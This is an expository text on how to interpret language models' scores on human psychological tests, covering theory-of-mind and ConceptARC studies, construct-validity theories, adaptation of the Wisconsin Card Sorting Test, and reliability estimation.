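Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief story. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where John will look for it. A child who says "in the box" has confused what John believes with what is true.

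In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about the level of a six-year-old. The newer GPT-3.5 did even better.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then gave GPT-3.5 slightly altered versions of the stories. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. The model had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

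| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

"Chocolate" is right only for the original story. In another test, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat out of the basket himself. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was still in the basket. The model seems to have learned that people in this kind of story look in the wrong place.

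The model's answers also depended on trivial details of the text. When Ullman asked what Sam, who had the transparent bag, loved eating, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", the right answer. An accidental double space in the prompt made it favour "chocolate" instead.

Ullman argues that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, we should suspect it has memorised a times table rather than report that it is 99% of the way to multiplying. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) records Kosinski's objection that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks.

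Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses much stricter scoring. Each task has one false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model that always predicts a mistaken belief will fail the true-belief stories. According to the preprint, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task, so a model choosing at random between two answers would solve about one task in 65,000. Models older than GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. The controls removed most of the older models' apparent ability, but GPT-4 still did as well as six-year-olds in past studies.

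Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B with 1,907 people across several experiments. In the main experiment, each model took five tests 15 times, and about 50 people took each test. The researchers wrote new items for the four tests that were already public to check for memorisation, and mostly found none. Some new items were easier for people than the old ones, so people should take new items too before researchers draw strong conclusions from a change in a model's score.

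All three models and nearly all the people got the ordinary false-belief stories right. When the researchers tried alterations like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, as before. But a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that such changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. If people fail these items too, a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it lacks a theory of mind.

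On one test of faux pas, GPT-4's failure and Llama 2's success were both misleading. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people, usually because it said the story did not give enough information. Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored higher than people and was perfect in all but one run.

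Strachan and colleagues rephrased the question to ask whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now got every answer right, so it could draw the inference but had been reluctant to commit to it. They then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker seemed not to know, might or might not have known, or seemed to know. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as did those of 900 people. Llama 2 did not distinguish the second version from the third, and it always said that someone had made an offensive remark. The right answer on the original test was always "no", so habitually assuming that the speaker didn't know was enough for a nearly perfect score.

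People also disagree about what it would mean for a model to have a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing those answers in the same way. Most of the favourable studies are about the answers and most of the unfavourable ones are about the computation, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its forehead on seeing its reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for animals.

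Researchers who study animals have long had to rule out simpler explanations like this. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcome Kosinski's controls but ask for more, including controls for learned associations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still lists memorised wording as a possible explanation of GPT-4's scores.

The models in this dispute date from 2023 or earlier. Testing a 2026 model on Ullman's stories would reveal little about its abilities, because the stories have been public for over three years and the model may have trained on them. Hu and colleagues warn that developers of closed models may keep training on new test items as people submit them, which could improve a model's answers to those items without changing its underlying method. A fair test of a current model would need newly altered stories, which should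 also be tested on people.

### The rule behind a right answer

ConceptARC is a simpler set of puzzles in the style of ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used to study errors. Its puzzles are built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was still far behind people on ConceptARC.

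By 2025 the best models had caught up with people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model to produce the grid and state its rule. An earlier study had collected grids and rules from people, including 2,456 usable rules for correct grids. Beger and Yi's team sorted rules into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit them.

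| Solver | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | No clear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it would fail if someone swapped the digits for red and blue.

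Mitchell, who worked on the study, says that when their grid was right, models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The human figure leaves out the 19% of cases where the person's rule was missing or unclear. If all of those cases had involved unintended rules, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the gap could be smaller than 20 points.

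A stated rule might also differ from whatever produced the grid. Beger and colleagues found that the rule and grid matched more than 90% of the time, but the rules were not very stable. When each model did 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. People saw the puzzles in colours, whereas the models were given digits. People working from digits might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

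In a follow-up experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the puzzles' digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Replacing the digits in the same way would be an easy way to check how much the near-perfect scores of the strongest 2026 models depend on the usual format.

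The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. Partly for this reason, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models with public weights so that others could repeat the work. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, ranging from 33% on counting to 83% on finding the centre. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This means Qwen3.5-27B got about half of the grids right, on average, in the puzzles it did not fully solve. A single correct grid is therefore poor evidence that a model has found a rule that works for the whole puzzle.

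Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. These were similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles belonged to different concepts. The models had apparently learned real regularities in the puzzles, though mostly not the concepts that the benchmark's designers used to organise them.

### When the presentation causes the failure

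Tokenisation is the most familiar example of a question's presentation hiding a model's ability. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens, with no separate input for each letter. To count the r's, it must have learned how those tokens are spelled, so it can get the number wrong even if it counts well. Putting a space between the letters usually gives each one its own token. The letter-string problems were already written this way, so tokenisation probably isn't why the GPT models failed them.

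The required answer format can also affect a model's score. In Beger and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60% on the text version of ConceptARC without extra tools. Many of the answers marked wrong were correct grids with the wrong punctuation, such as commas between the rows. Accepting these raised its score to 72.5%, almost the same as people's, but made no difference for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting. The strict format had made Claude look much worse than the other two at abstract reasoning, though part of the gap came from how well the models followed layout instructions.

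Showing the models the puzzles as images, as people had seen them, had a far larger effect. The accuracy of o3 fell from 77% to 6%. It rose to 29% when o3 could also run Python code, which it often used to analyse the image. The models frequently misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Even with code, o3 made a visual error of this kind in about half of the puzzles.

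Comparing the models' stated rules with their grids shows how much of this was a problem with seeing. With pictures and code, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24% and 6%. The grid score is the right measure for someone who needs a model to complete picture puzzles, but it underestimates how often these models understood the concept.

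## What it means for a test to be valid

OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles. That figure describes its answers. Calling it a measure of abstract reasoning is an interpretation, and psychologists have argued for about a century over what makes such an interpretation valid. The argument for validating human tests afresh before using them on models runs as follows:

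1. A score tells us about an underlying ability only through evidence that connects the two in the kind of test taker who produced it.
2. For human tests, that evidence comes from people.
3. Language models differ from people in ways that could break the connection.
4. Anyone who reads a model's score as a measure of the same ability therefore needs new evidence, from models.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, illustrate the problem with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. Their title makes a stronger claim than the argument above, which shows only that a score on a human test can't establish by itself that a model has abilities like ours. The argument doesn't show that models lack these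 abilities, and Sühr and colleagues accept, for instance, that nobody can prove that a model has no personality.

### Checking the premises

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use an imaginary example to show when a score needs supporting evidence. Scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on being told they have failed an exam. A researcher who reports only this correlation has nothing more to defend. But if the researcher adds that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. The researcher then needs more evidence to decide between the two. In the example, the evidence fits anxiety better than ambition, because X also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly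 at all with social class or career aims.

The premise concerns what we can justifiably conclude from a score. A good thermometer measures temperature even if no one has checked it, but people who rely on an unchecked thermometer are guessing that it works. What we can conclude also depends on who took the test. Sühr and colleagues point out that the SAT, an American college admissions test, is unsuitable for young children because its designers built it for older teenagers. A six-year-old's score on the mathematics questions would probably reflect reading ability more than mathematical ability.

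The evidence for human tests comes from people mostly for historical reasons. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". But some evidence does not depend on who takes the test. A teacher can check that an arithmetic test includes sums with carrying by reading the questions, and the result holds for models too. Norms and correlations between items do not carry over from people to models in this way.

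A difference between test-takers matters to a test's validity only if it could affect how the score comes about. Nobody validates digit span separately for left-handers, for example. But some differences between models and people could affect how the score comes about. In digit span, the list of digits stays in the model's input while it answers, and with any published test, the model may have trained on the items.

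Sühr and colleagues describe two ways in which such differences can make an interpretation invalid. In a population mismatch, the items relate to the ability differently in models than in people. In a construct mismatch, the ability, which psychologists defined by studying people, may not correspond to any real pattern in what models do. More data about the items could help with a population mismatch, but a construct mismatch would require finding a different ability to measure.

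Models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human patterns, including which abilities tend to go together. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it gives researchers some hope that human tests can be validated for models. But learning from human writing is a poor reason to expect a model to have human limits on memory, because writing mostly records what people concluded and seldom how much they could hold in mind while they were thinking.

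It is less clear how much new evidence the argument requires. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) require researchers who compare several models to use a test validated for each model. Developers release new models every few months, so very few comparisons would meet a strict reading of this requirement.

Psychologists are more flexible when they test people. Their main guide is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition lets researchers rely on earlier studies in a new situation if there are many such studies and the situation is similar. If the situation differs markedly, they need evidence from it. By the same reasoning, evidence about one version of a model might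 carry over to the next, but evidence about people would not carry over to models.

Under the *Standards*, anyone who interprets a test's scores in a way its developer has not supported must also justify that interpretation. Researchers who tested early language models seldom did this. Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from 2022 and 2023 and judged that five did not mention validity, 13 discussed it without investigating it, and seven investigated it in some way.

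### When the test is the work itself

The strongest objection is that we can interpret many tests without assuming a hidden ability. If we want to know whether a model can add, we can ask it to add. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for this, writing that when a test samples the work that matters, the behaviour in it "may be an end in itself".

Take sums of two three-digit numbers. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 of them. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 at random and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be

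$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the model would get at least 99.7% of all such sums right under the same conditions. This conclusion requires a random sample and correct marking, but no theory of arithmetic ability. Contamination doesn't undermine it, because a model that had memorised all 810,000 answers would still give the right ones.

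The objection holds for much practical testing. A company that wants a model to extract dates from invoices can test it on a representative sample of its invoices. But the result applies only to the kind of task sampled. A model that has memorised a table of three-digit sums might fail on four-digit ones, and a new supplier may send the company invoices unlike those in its sample.

There is no agreed set of tasks that a test of "reasoning" could sample from. Cronbach and Meehl thought that construct validation becomes necessary in such cases. Freiesleben (2026) writes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that when we hear that someone reasons well, we expect them to cope with mathematical problems and complicated legal cases, and probably to have a good memory and broad knowledge too. A set of logic puzzles tests very little of this.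 Psychologists can defend some of the wider expectations about people with decades of correlations. To apply them to a model, they would need to know that its abilities correlate in a similar way.

Similarly, a claim about a model's short-term memory goes beyond the task in a digit span test. Some tests partly sample the work that matters. GPT-4's developers reported its results on the American bar exam, which includes legal problems like those lawyers face. But when a person passes, we also assume things the exam hardly checks, such as that they won't invent precedents. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The lawyers may never have heard of GPT-4's exam result, so this is weak evidence that the test misled anyone. But it shows that a model can invent precedents, and that assuming it won't can do harm.

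Researchers can avoid claims about hidden abilities in two ways. One is to define reasoning as whatever the test measures. A high-scoring model then reasons well by definition, but this gives us no grounds to expect anything about its performance outside the test. The other is to use the score only for prediction. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks but finds that a block test predicts something useful about them. Digit span might likewise predict how accurately models copy account numbers between documents, whether or not it measures memory. Researchers would have to test models on both tasks to find out, so the predictive approach also needs new evidence from models.

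### Digit span under three accounts of validity

For claims that do involve a construct, theorists disagree about what validation has to show.

Cronbach and Meehl held that scientists say what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called a connected set of such laws a nomological network. Some of the laws relate constructs to each other, and at least some must involve things people can observe. The laws can be statistical, and the network may be very sparse at first.

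A test can end up more trustworthy than the standard people first used to judge it, as happened with temperature. People started with how hot things felt. They found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, and they came to trust it over their own hands. Physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat.

For digit span, the network might predict that people who can repeat long lists of digits can also repeat long lists of letters, and that digit span is less closely related to vocabulary than to letter span. It might also predict that saying "the, the, the" while listening shortens a person's span by interfering with silent rehearsal. Each successful prediction supports both the theory of short-term memory and the claim that digit span measures it.

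The correlations are hard to obtain with models. All six models in de Langis and colleagues' study repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, and a score that does not vary can't correlate with anything. Researchers would need lists long enough for some models to fail. Backward spans did vary, but with only six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

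One prediction has already had a partial test. If digit span and Huang and colleagues' number-guessing game both depend on short-term memory, a model that does very well on one should do reasonably well on the other, but Llama 3.1 70B did well only on digit span. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction, and all of them are plausible here:

- The test does not measure the construct. Llama may simply have copied the digits.
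- The theory is wrong. Nothing in a model may correspond to a single short-term memory that serves both tasks.
- The experiment was a poor test of the theory. The guessing game also requires a model to choose a number of its own.

In their view, researchers may keep investigating any of these, but after a well-founded negative result, people who want to use the test should wait until someone has resolved the conflict.

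Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane moved the focus from the meaning of a construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. On their account, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of those scores. Kane proposed writing out the reasoning from the answers to the conclusion and looking for the weakest step.

The same test score can be good evidence for one conclusion and almost none for another. Suppose a bank wants a model to copy 20-digit reference numbers from one form to another. To rely on a digit span score, the bank must assume that the researchers marked the answers correctly, that the model would do as well on other lists, and that copying in the test resembles copying on the bank's forms. These assumptions are all plausible and easy to check. If the bank also wants the model to remember a customer's request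 throughout a long conversation, the last assumption is much weaker, because a list of digits is very unlike thousands of words of conversation. The score is even weaker evidence that the model has a better memory than people.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) returns to a simpler idea, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Under this definition, validity is a fact about the test and does not depend on what anyone knows about the test or does with it. A correlation between the attribute and the results is not enough. For example, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but measuring their feet does not measure their reading. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the processes through which an attribute affects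 scores, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

Showing that an attribute exists can take a long time. Sühr and colleagues, who adopt this definition, give the example of working memory, roughly the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Starting in 1974, psychologists proposed that working memory was more than short-term memory, and decades of experiments built up evidence that the two are connected but distinct. This distinction also makes digit span harder to interpret, because repeating digits backwards requires rearranging them as well as holding them in mind.

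Under Borsboom's conditions, forward digit span is a valid test of a model's memory only if the model holds the digits in a limited store and a larger store would produce a longer span. The model might instead read the digits from its input and copy them. If the model's weights are open, researchers could test for copying by disabling its induction heads, the components that continue a repeated sequence. If the model could then no longer repeat the list, that would support the copying explanation, but researchers would need to check that they had not damaged the model in general.

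In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from group data alone. Differences in memory capacity may explain why people's memory spans differ, but it doesn't follow that a quantity called capacity is at work inside any one person. To show that, researchers have to study the process in individuals. Similarly, a latent variable inferred from the scores of a hundred models describes how the models differ, but it may not correspond to anything inside a particular model.

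### Freiesleben's case for nomological networks

On any of these accounts, there is currently too little evidence to claim that a model has a memory capacity of more than 50 digits. The choice of account matters more for a construct like reasoning. Freiesleben argues that researchers who study reasoning in language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl.

Freiesleben objects that Borsboom's account is too demanding. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as a good reasoner would. Interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as recalling a fact about Paris or adding two numbers. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that reasoning in models can't be measured at all, because people find words like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do. Defining a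 model's reasoning ability as its behaviour on reasoning tasks would mean giving up the causal claim and ending up with a network of correlations anyway, since behaviour on one task doesn't cause behaviour on another.

He objects to Messick and Kane's account for a different reason. The account covers so much, even the ethics of using a test, that it is hard to say where validity is established. It also gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He notes that Kane himself thought conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need the support of a nomological network.

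Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of how human abilities relate. It has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general ability at the top. His procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the network, including how reasoning should relate to other abilities.
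2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task. Check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with independent benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any practical outcome people want to use it for.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, calculate it for many models, and see whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts. In his example, reasoning should go with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
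4. If the predictions fail, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them. Revising the network would also change what "reasoning" means. He wants to begin with a human theory partly because people will understand the word in its human sense. If researchers then changed the network a lot to fit models, the score might describe models better, but people could no longer take it to measure reasoning in that sense.

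A supporter of Borsboom's account can reply that correlations between models are too easy to get. Sühr and colleagues point out that different benchmarks may agree because they all reflect the computing power that went into training. Suppose scores on two tests, $X$ and $Y$, each correlate at 0.8 with training compute $C$ and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at

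$$r_{XY} = r_{XC}\, r_{YC} = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

A test of reasoning would then seem related to working memory, as predicted, even if it measured something else. It would probably also correlate with emotional intelligence, contrary to the prediction. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing models with similar training compute, but that would leave fewer models to compare.

Freiesleben considers it an advantage that researchers can give the same model many tests, which is hard to do with people. This makes it easier to cover many constructs, but it doesn't provide many independent test takers. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard and noted that many were variants of very few original models.

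They also see an advantage for the causal approach. Researchers can alter a model's training data, weights or prompt and check whether its scores change as a theory predicts. They can also repeat the test without the model remembering earlier runs, and make it far longer than any person would tolerate. This makes causal claims easier to test in models than in people, though it doesn't settle which alterations would count as a change in reasoning.

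Freiesleben has a partial answer. If reasoning has a causal structure in models, it should produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is necessary even on Borsboom's account. If it doesn't, he thinks a good fit still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms. Borsboom's supporters would disagree, because they think a test can't measure something that doesn't exist.

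Defenders of Messick and Kane have less to dispute, because they can include a nomological network in their argument when a claim involves a theoretical construct and leave it out when the claim is only about observable performance. Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can be complementary, and that the inferential one will be more useful for considering the legal and ethical implications of scores. He mainly argues that researchers should clarify the construct before they build a benchmark. That seems right for a scientist who wants to know whether models reason, but it seems better for a hospital choosing a model to start from the intended use, which may never require knowing whether the model reasons.

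### Kinds of evidence and threats to validity

Researchers can collect useful evidence without settling this dispute. The *Standards*, whose definition of validity is close to Messick's and Kane's, group the evidence under five headings. The table applies them to forward digit span.

| Kind of evidence | For people | For models |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do experts agree that repeating digits calls for short-term memory? | Does it still do so when the list stays in the input? |
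| Response processes | Do people rehearse the digits or group them? | Do the activations show copying? |
| Internal structure | Do the lists relate to each other as one ability would predict? | Do they do so in models, and in the same way as in people (measurement invariance)? |
| Relations to other variables | Does span go with letter span more than with vocabulary? | Does span go with other tasks that require retaining information? |
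| Consequences | Do patients benefit when doctors use the test? | Do companies that choose models by span get the reliability they expected? |

A claim does not always need all five kinds of evidence. The *Standards* ask researchers to break the claim into smaller propositions and support each one. Strong evidence for one proposition does not make up for missing evidence for another. For example, an analysis might show beyond doubt that all the digit lists measure the same thing without showing whether that thing is memory or copying.

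Evidence about relations to other variables can be convergent, when a test correlates with measures of the same construct, or discriminant, when it correlates less with measures of different ones. Such evidence can also come from experiments. Cronbach and Meehl borrow an example from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's score on an intelligence test and also improves their thinking in school, that supports the test's validity. If it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

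Researchers can apply this idea to a model by training it on questions like those in a benchmark and then testing it on different tasks. Sühr and colleagues discuss MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that includes 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If the score is a simple average over all questions, extra training in law can raise it much more than extra training in chemistry. They think it would be absurd to say that the law training had increased the model's general intelligence.

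The *Standards* also name two common reasons why a score may not mean what it seems to. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when an anxiety test covers physical reactions but not worried thoughts. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something outside the construct, such as how familiar people are with the subject of a passage in a reading test.

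Even with people, digit span doesn't test memory for faces or places, and someone with a good memory may score badly because of poor hearing. Both problems are much worse with a model, because skill at copying may account for its whole score.

Irrelevant variance can raise a score, as contamination does, or lower it, as the strict punctuation rule in Beger and colleagues' study did for Claude Sonnet 4. Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on how researchers define the construct. When o3 misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, the error was irrelevant to abstract reasoning but central to solving visual puzzles. Researchers should therefore define the construct before they decide which parts of a human test to change for a model.

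Both threats also help to decide when bad consequences count against a test's validity. Under the *Standards*, if an employer's test leads it to hire fewer people from one group, whether this counts against validity depends on the cause. A test that demands difficult reading for a job that involves little reading has a validity problem, because the scores partly reflect an irrelevant skill. If the test accurately measures skills that the job requires, the different hiring rates may still be a reason not to use it, but they don't make the interpretation of the scores invalid. The same distinction applies when a company uses test results to justify replacing its clerks with a model. If the model then makes errors because the test left out half of the clerks' work, the interpretation of the scores was invalid. If the model does the work well and the clerks lose their jobs, the job losses raise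 a serious question about the company's decision but don't affect the test's validity.

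## Adapting a human test for a model and checking its reliability

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to work out the rule for sorting a set of cards. Each card shows a number of coloured shapes, such as two red triangles, and the rule may be to match cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each choice was right or wrong, and changes the rule without warning once the person has found it. Psychologists use the test to measure cognitive flexibility, which includes the ability to drop a rule that has stopped working and look for another.

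Researchers have to alter this test before they can give it to a language model. Two recent studies gave different versions of it to different models and got very different results. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with public weights, using instructions close to the human ones. The models sorted between 12% and 41% of the cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults in an older study. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested newer and mostly larger models, and the best of them did as well as people.

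### From cards to prompts

An adaptation can go through eight steps:

1. State the conclusion that the score should support.
2. Convert the test into a form the model can take.
3. Write items that the model has not seen.
4. Fix the prompt and the settings.
5. Add control conditions.
6. Give people the same version.
7. Score the answers.
8. Check the reliability and validity of the altered test.

Most of these steps can change what the test measures, and whether that matters depends on the conclusion you want to draw. A company that wants to know whether its model detects when a customer changes their mind halfway through an order can leave the earlier conversation in the model's input during the test, because the model will also have it in use. A psychologist who wants to compare the model's flexibility with a person's has less freedom to do this, because people taking the test have to remember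 which rules have failed.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes four uses of a model in research. It can be a tool for tasks such as labelling text, the subject of a claim about its abilities, a stand-in for a human population, or a theory of how people think. For labelling text, agreement with human coders may be enough. A claim about the model's abilities needs evidence of reliability and several kinds of validity, and using the model as a theory of human thinking also requires experiments on its internals.

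Converting the cards to text removes the need to see them, but a description like "two red triangles" also points out the three features a rule could use: number, colour and shape. A person looking at a picture has to notice these. New cards are easy to generate, and they stop a model from scoring well by recalling published answers. A model may still recognise the test and expect the rule to change, which examiners don't tell people in advance. Haznitrama and colleagues made a harder version with background colour as a fourth possible rule. A lower score on this version could be due to its being less familiar or to the extra rule the solver has to eliminate.

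The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the cards. De Langis and colleagues tried three prompts. The first followed the instructions given to human participants, the second added a strategy, and the third also organised everything under headings. The table gives the accuracy of the larger model from each of three families.

| Model | Close to human instructions | With a strategy | With a strategy and headings |
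|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 32% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 31% | 41% | 20% |

With the first prompt, all three models score about what they would get by picking one of the three rules at random for every card. With the last prompt, Qwen2 scores more than twice as high as Gemma 2, although the margins of error are wide. The strategy told models to keep a rule after a correct answer and try another after a wrong one. Examiners don't tell people this strategy because working it out is part of the test, so Qwen2's 52% is not comparable with the human 77%. Researchers who try several prompts should also choose between them on separate items, because tuning a prompt on the test itself makes the model look better than it is.

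Limits on answer length also need care. Haznitrama and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of two models for one test, because the models used up their output allowance before answering. This was a sensible way to get answers, but it meant comparing models under different conditions.

Control conditions help to explain a low score. If a model sorts badly even when the prompt states the current rule, it has trouble reading the cards or giving the answer in the right form. If it succeeds there but can't find a rule that never changes, it has trouble discovering rules, and the test can't yet measure its flexibility. The models in the de Langis study seem to have had trouble discovering rules. Inflexible people usually keep using the old rule after it has changed. Healthy adults made this error in 12% of their answers, and the models made it in 2% to 9%, because they had seldom learned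 the old rule well enough to keep using it. Their low accuracy is therefore weak evidence of inflexibility.

Giving people the adapted version of a test shows how much the adaptation has changed it. Haznitrama and colleagues had 11 people sort cards with and without a visible record of their earlier moves, since models always have one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.78 without the record and 0.84 with it. The record made the test a little easier but did not remove its main difficulty, because it never shows the current rule.

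Changing how a test is scored can also change the construct it measures. In the flanker task, a person responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the letters beside it. People get nearly all of these right, so psychologists measure how much longer they take when the other letters call for a different response. De Langis and colleagues couldn't measure a comparable reaction time in a model, so they used accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. A person under time pressure who responds 50 milliseconds slower and a model that gives the wrong answer both show an effect of distraction, but the two scores may not measure the same kind of attention.

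### Why perfect agreement can prove little

Psychologists often treat a score as a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation between test takers that comes from real differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_E$ that of the errors. If these are 15 and 5 points, the reliability is 225/250, or 0.9.

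There are three common ways to estimate it. For retest reliability, people take the same test twice and researchers correlate the results. For alternate-form reliability, they take two versions with different wordings or items. Internal consistency needs only one sitting, because it depends on whether people who do well on some items also do well on the others. Its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. When $k$ items vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with each other, alpha is

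$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Twenty such items give 0.90, so lengthening a test can by itself make it more consistent.

Retest agreement is very easy to get with a model, because at temperature zero it gives nearly the same answers every time. Löhn and colleagues point out that testing at this setting shows only a small part of how the model can behave.

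If a model gives the right option a probability of 51% on each of 20 two-option questions, it will get all 20 right on every run at temperature zero, but only about 10 right at a temperature of 1. If a slight rewording lowers that probability to 49%, the temperature-zero score drops from 100% to zero, and the runs still agree perfectly. Real questions would not all be so finely balanced, but agreement between temperature-zero runs would be just as uninformative. Retesting on different dates is more useful, since the developer of a closed model may change it without telling anyone.

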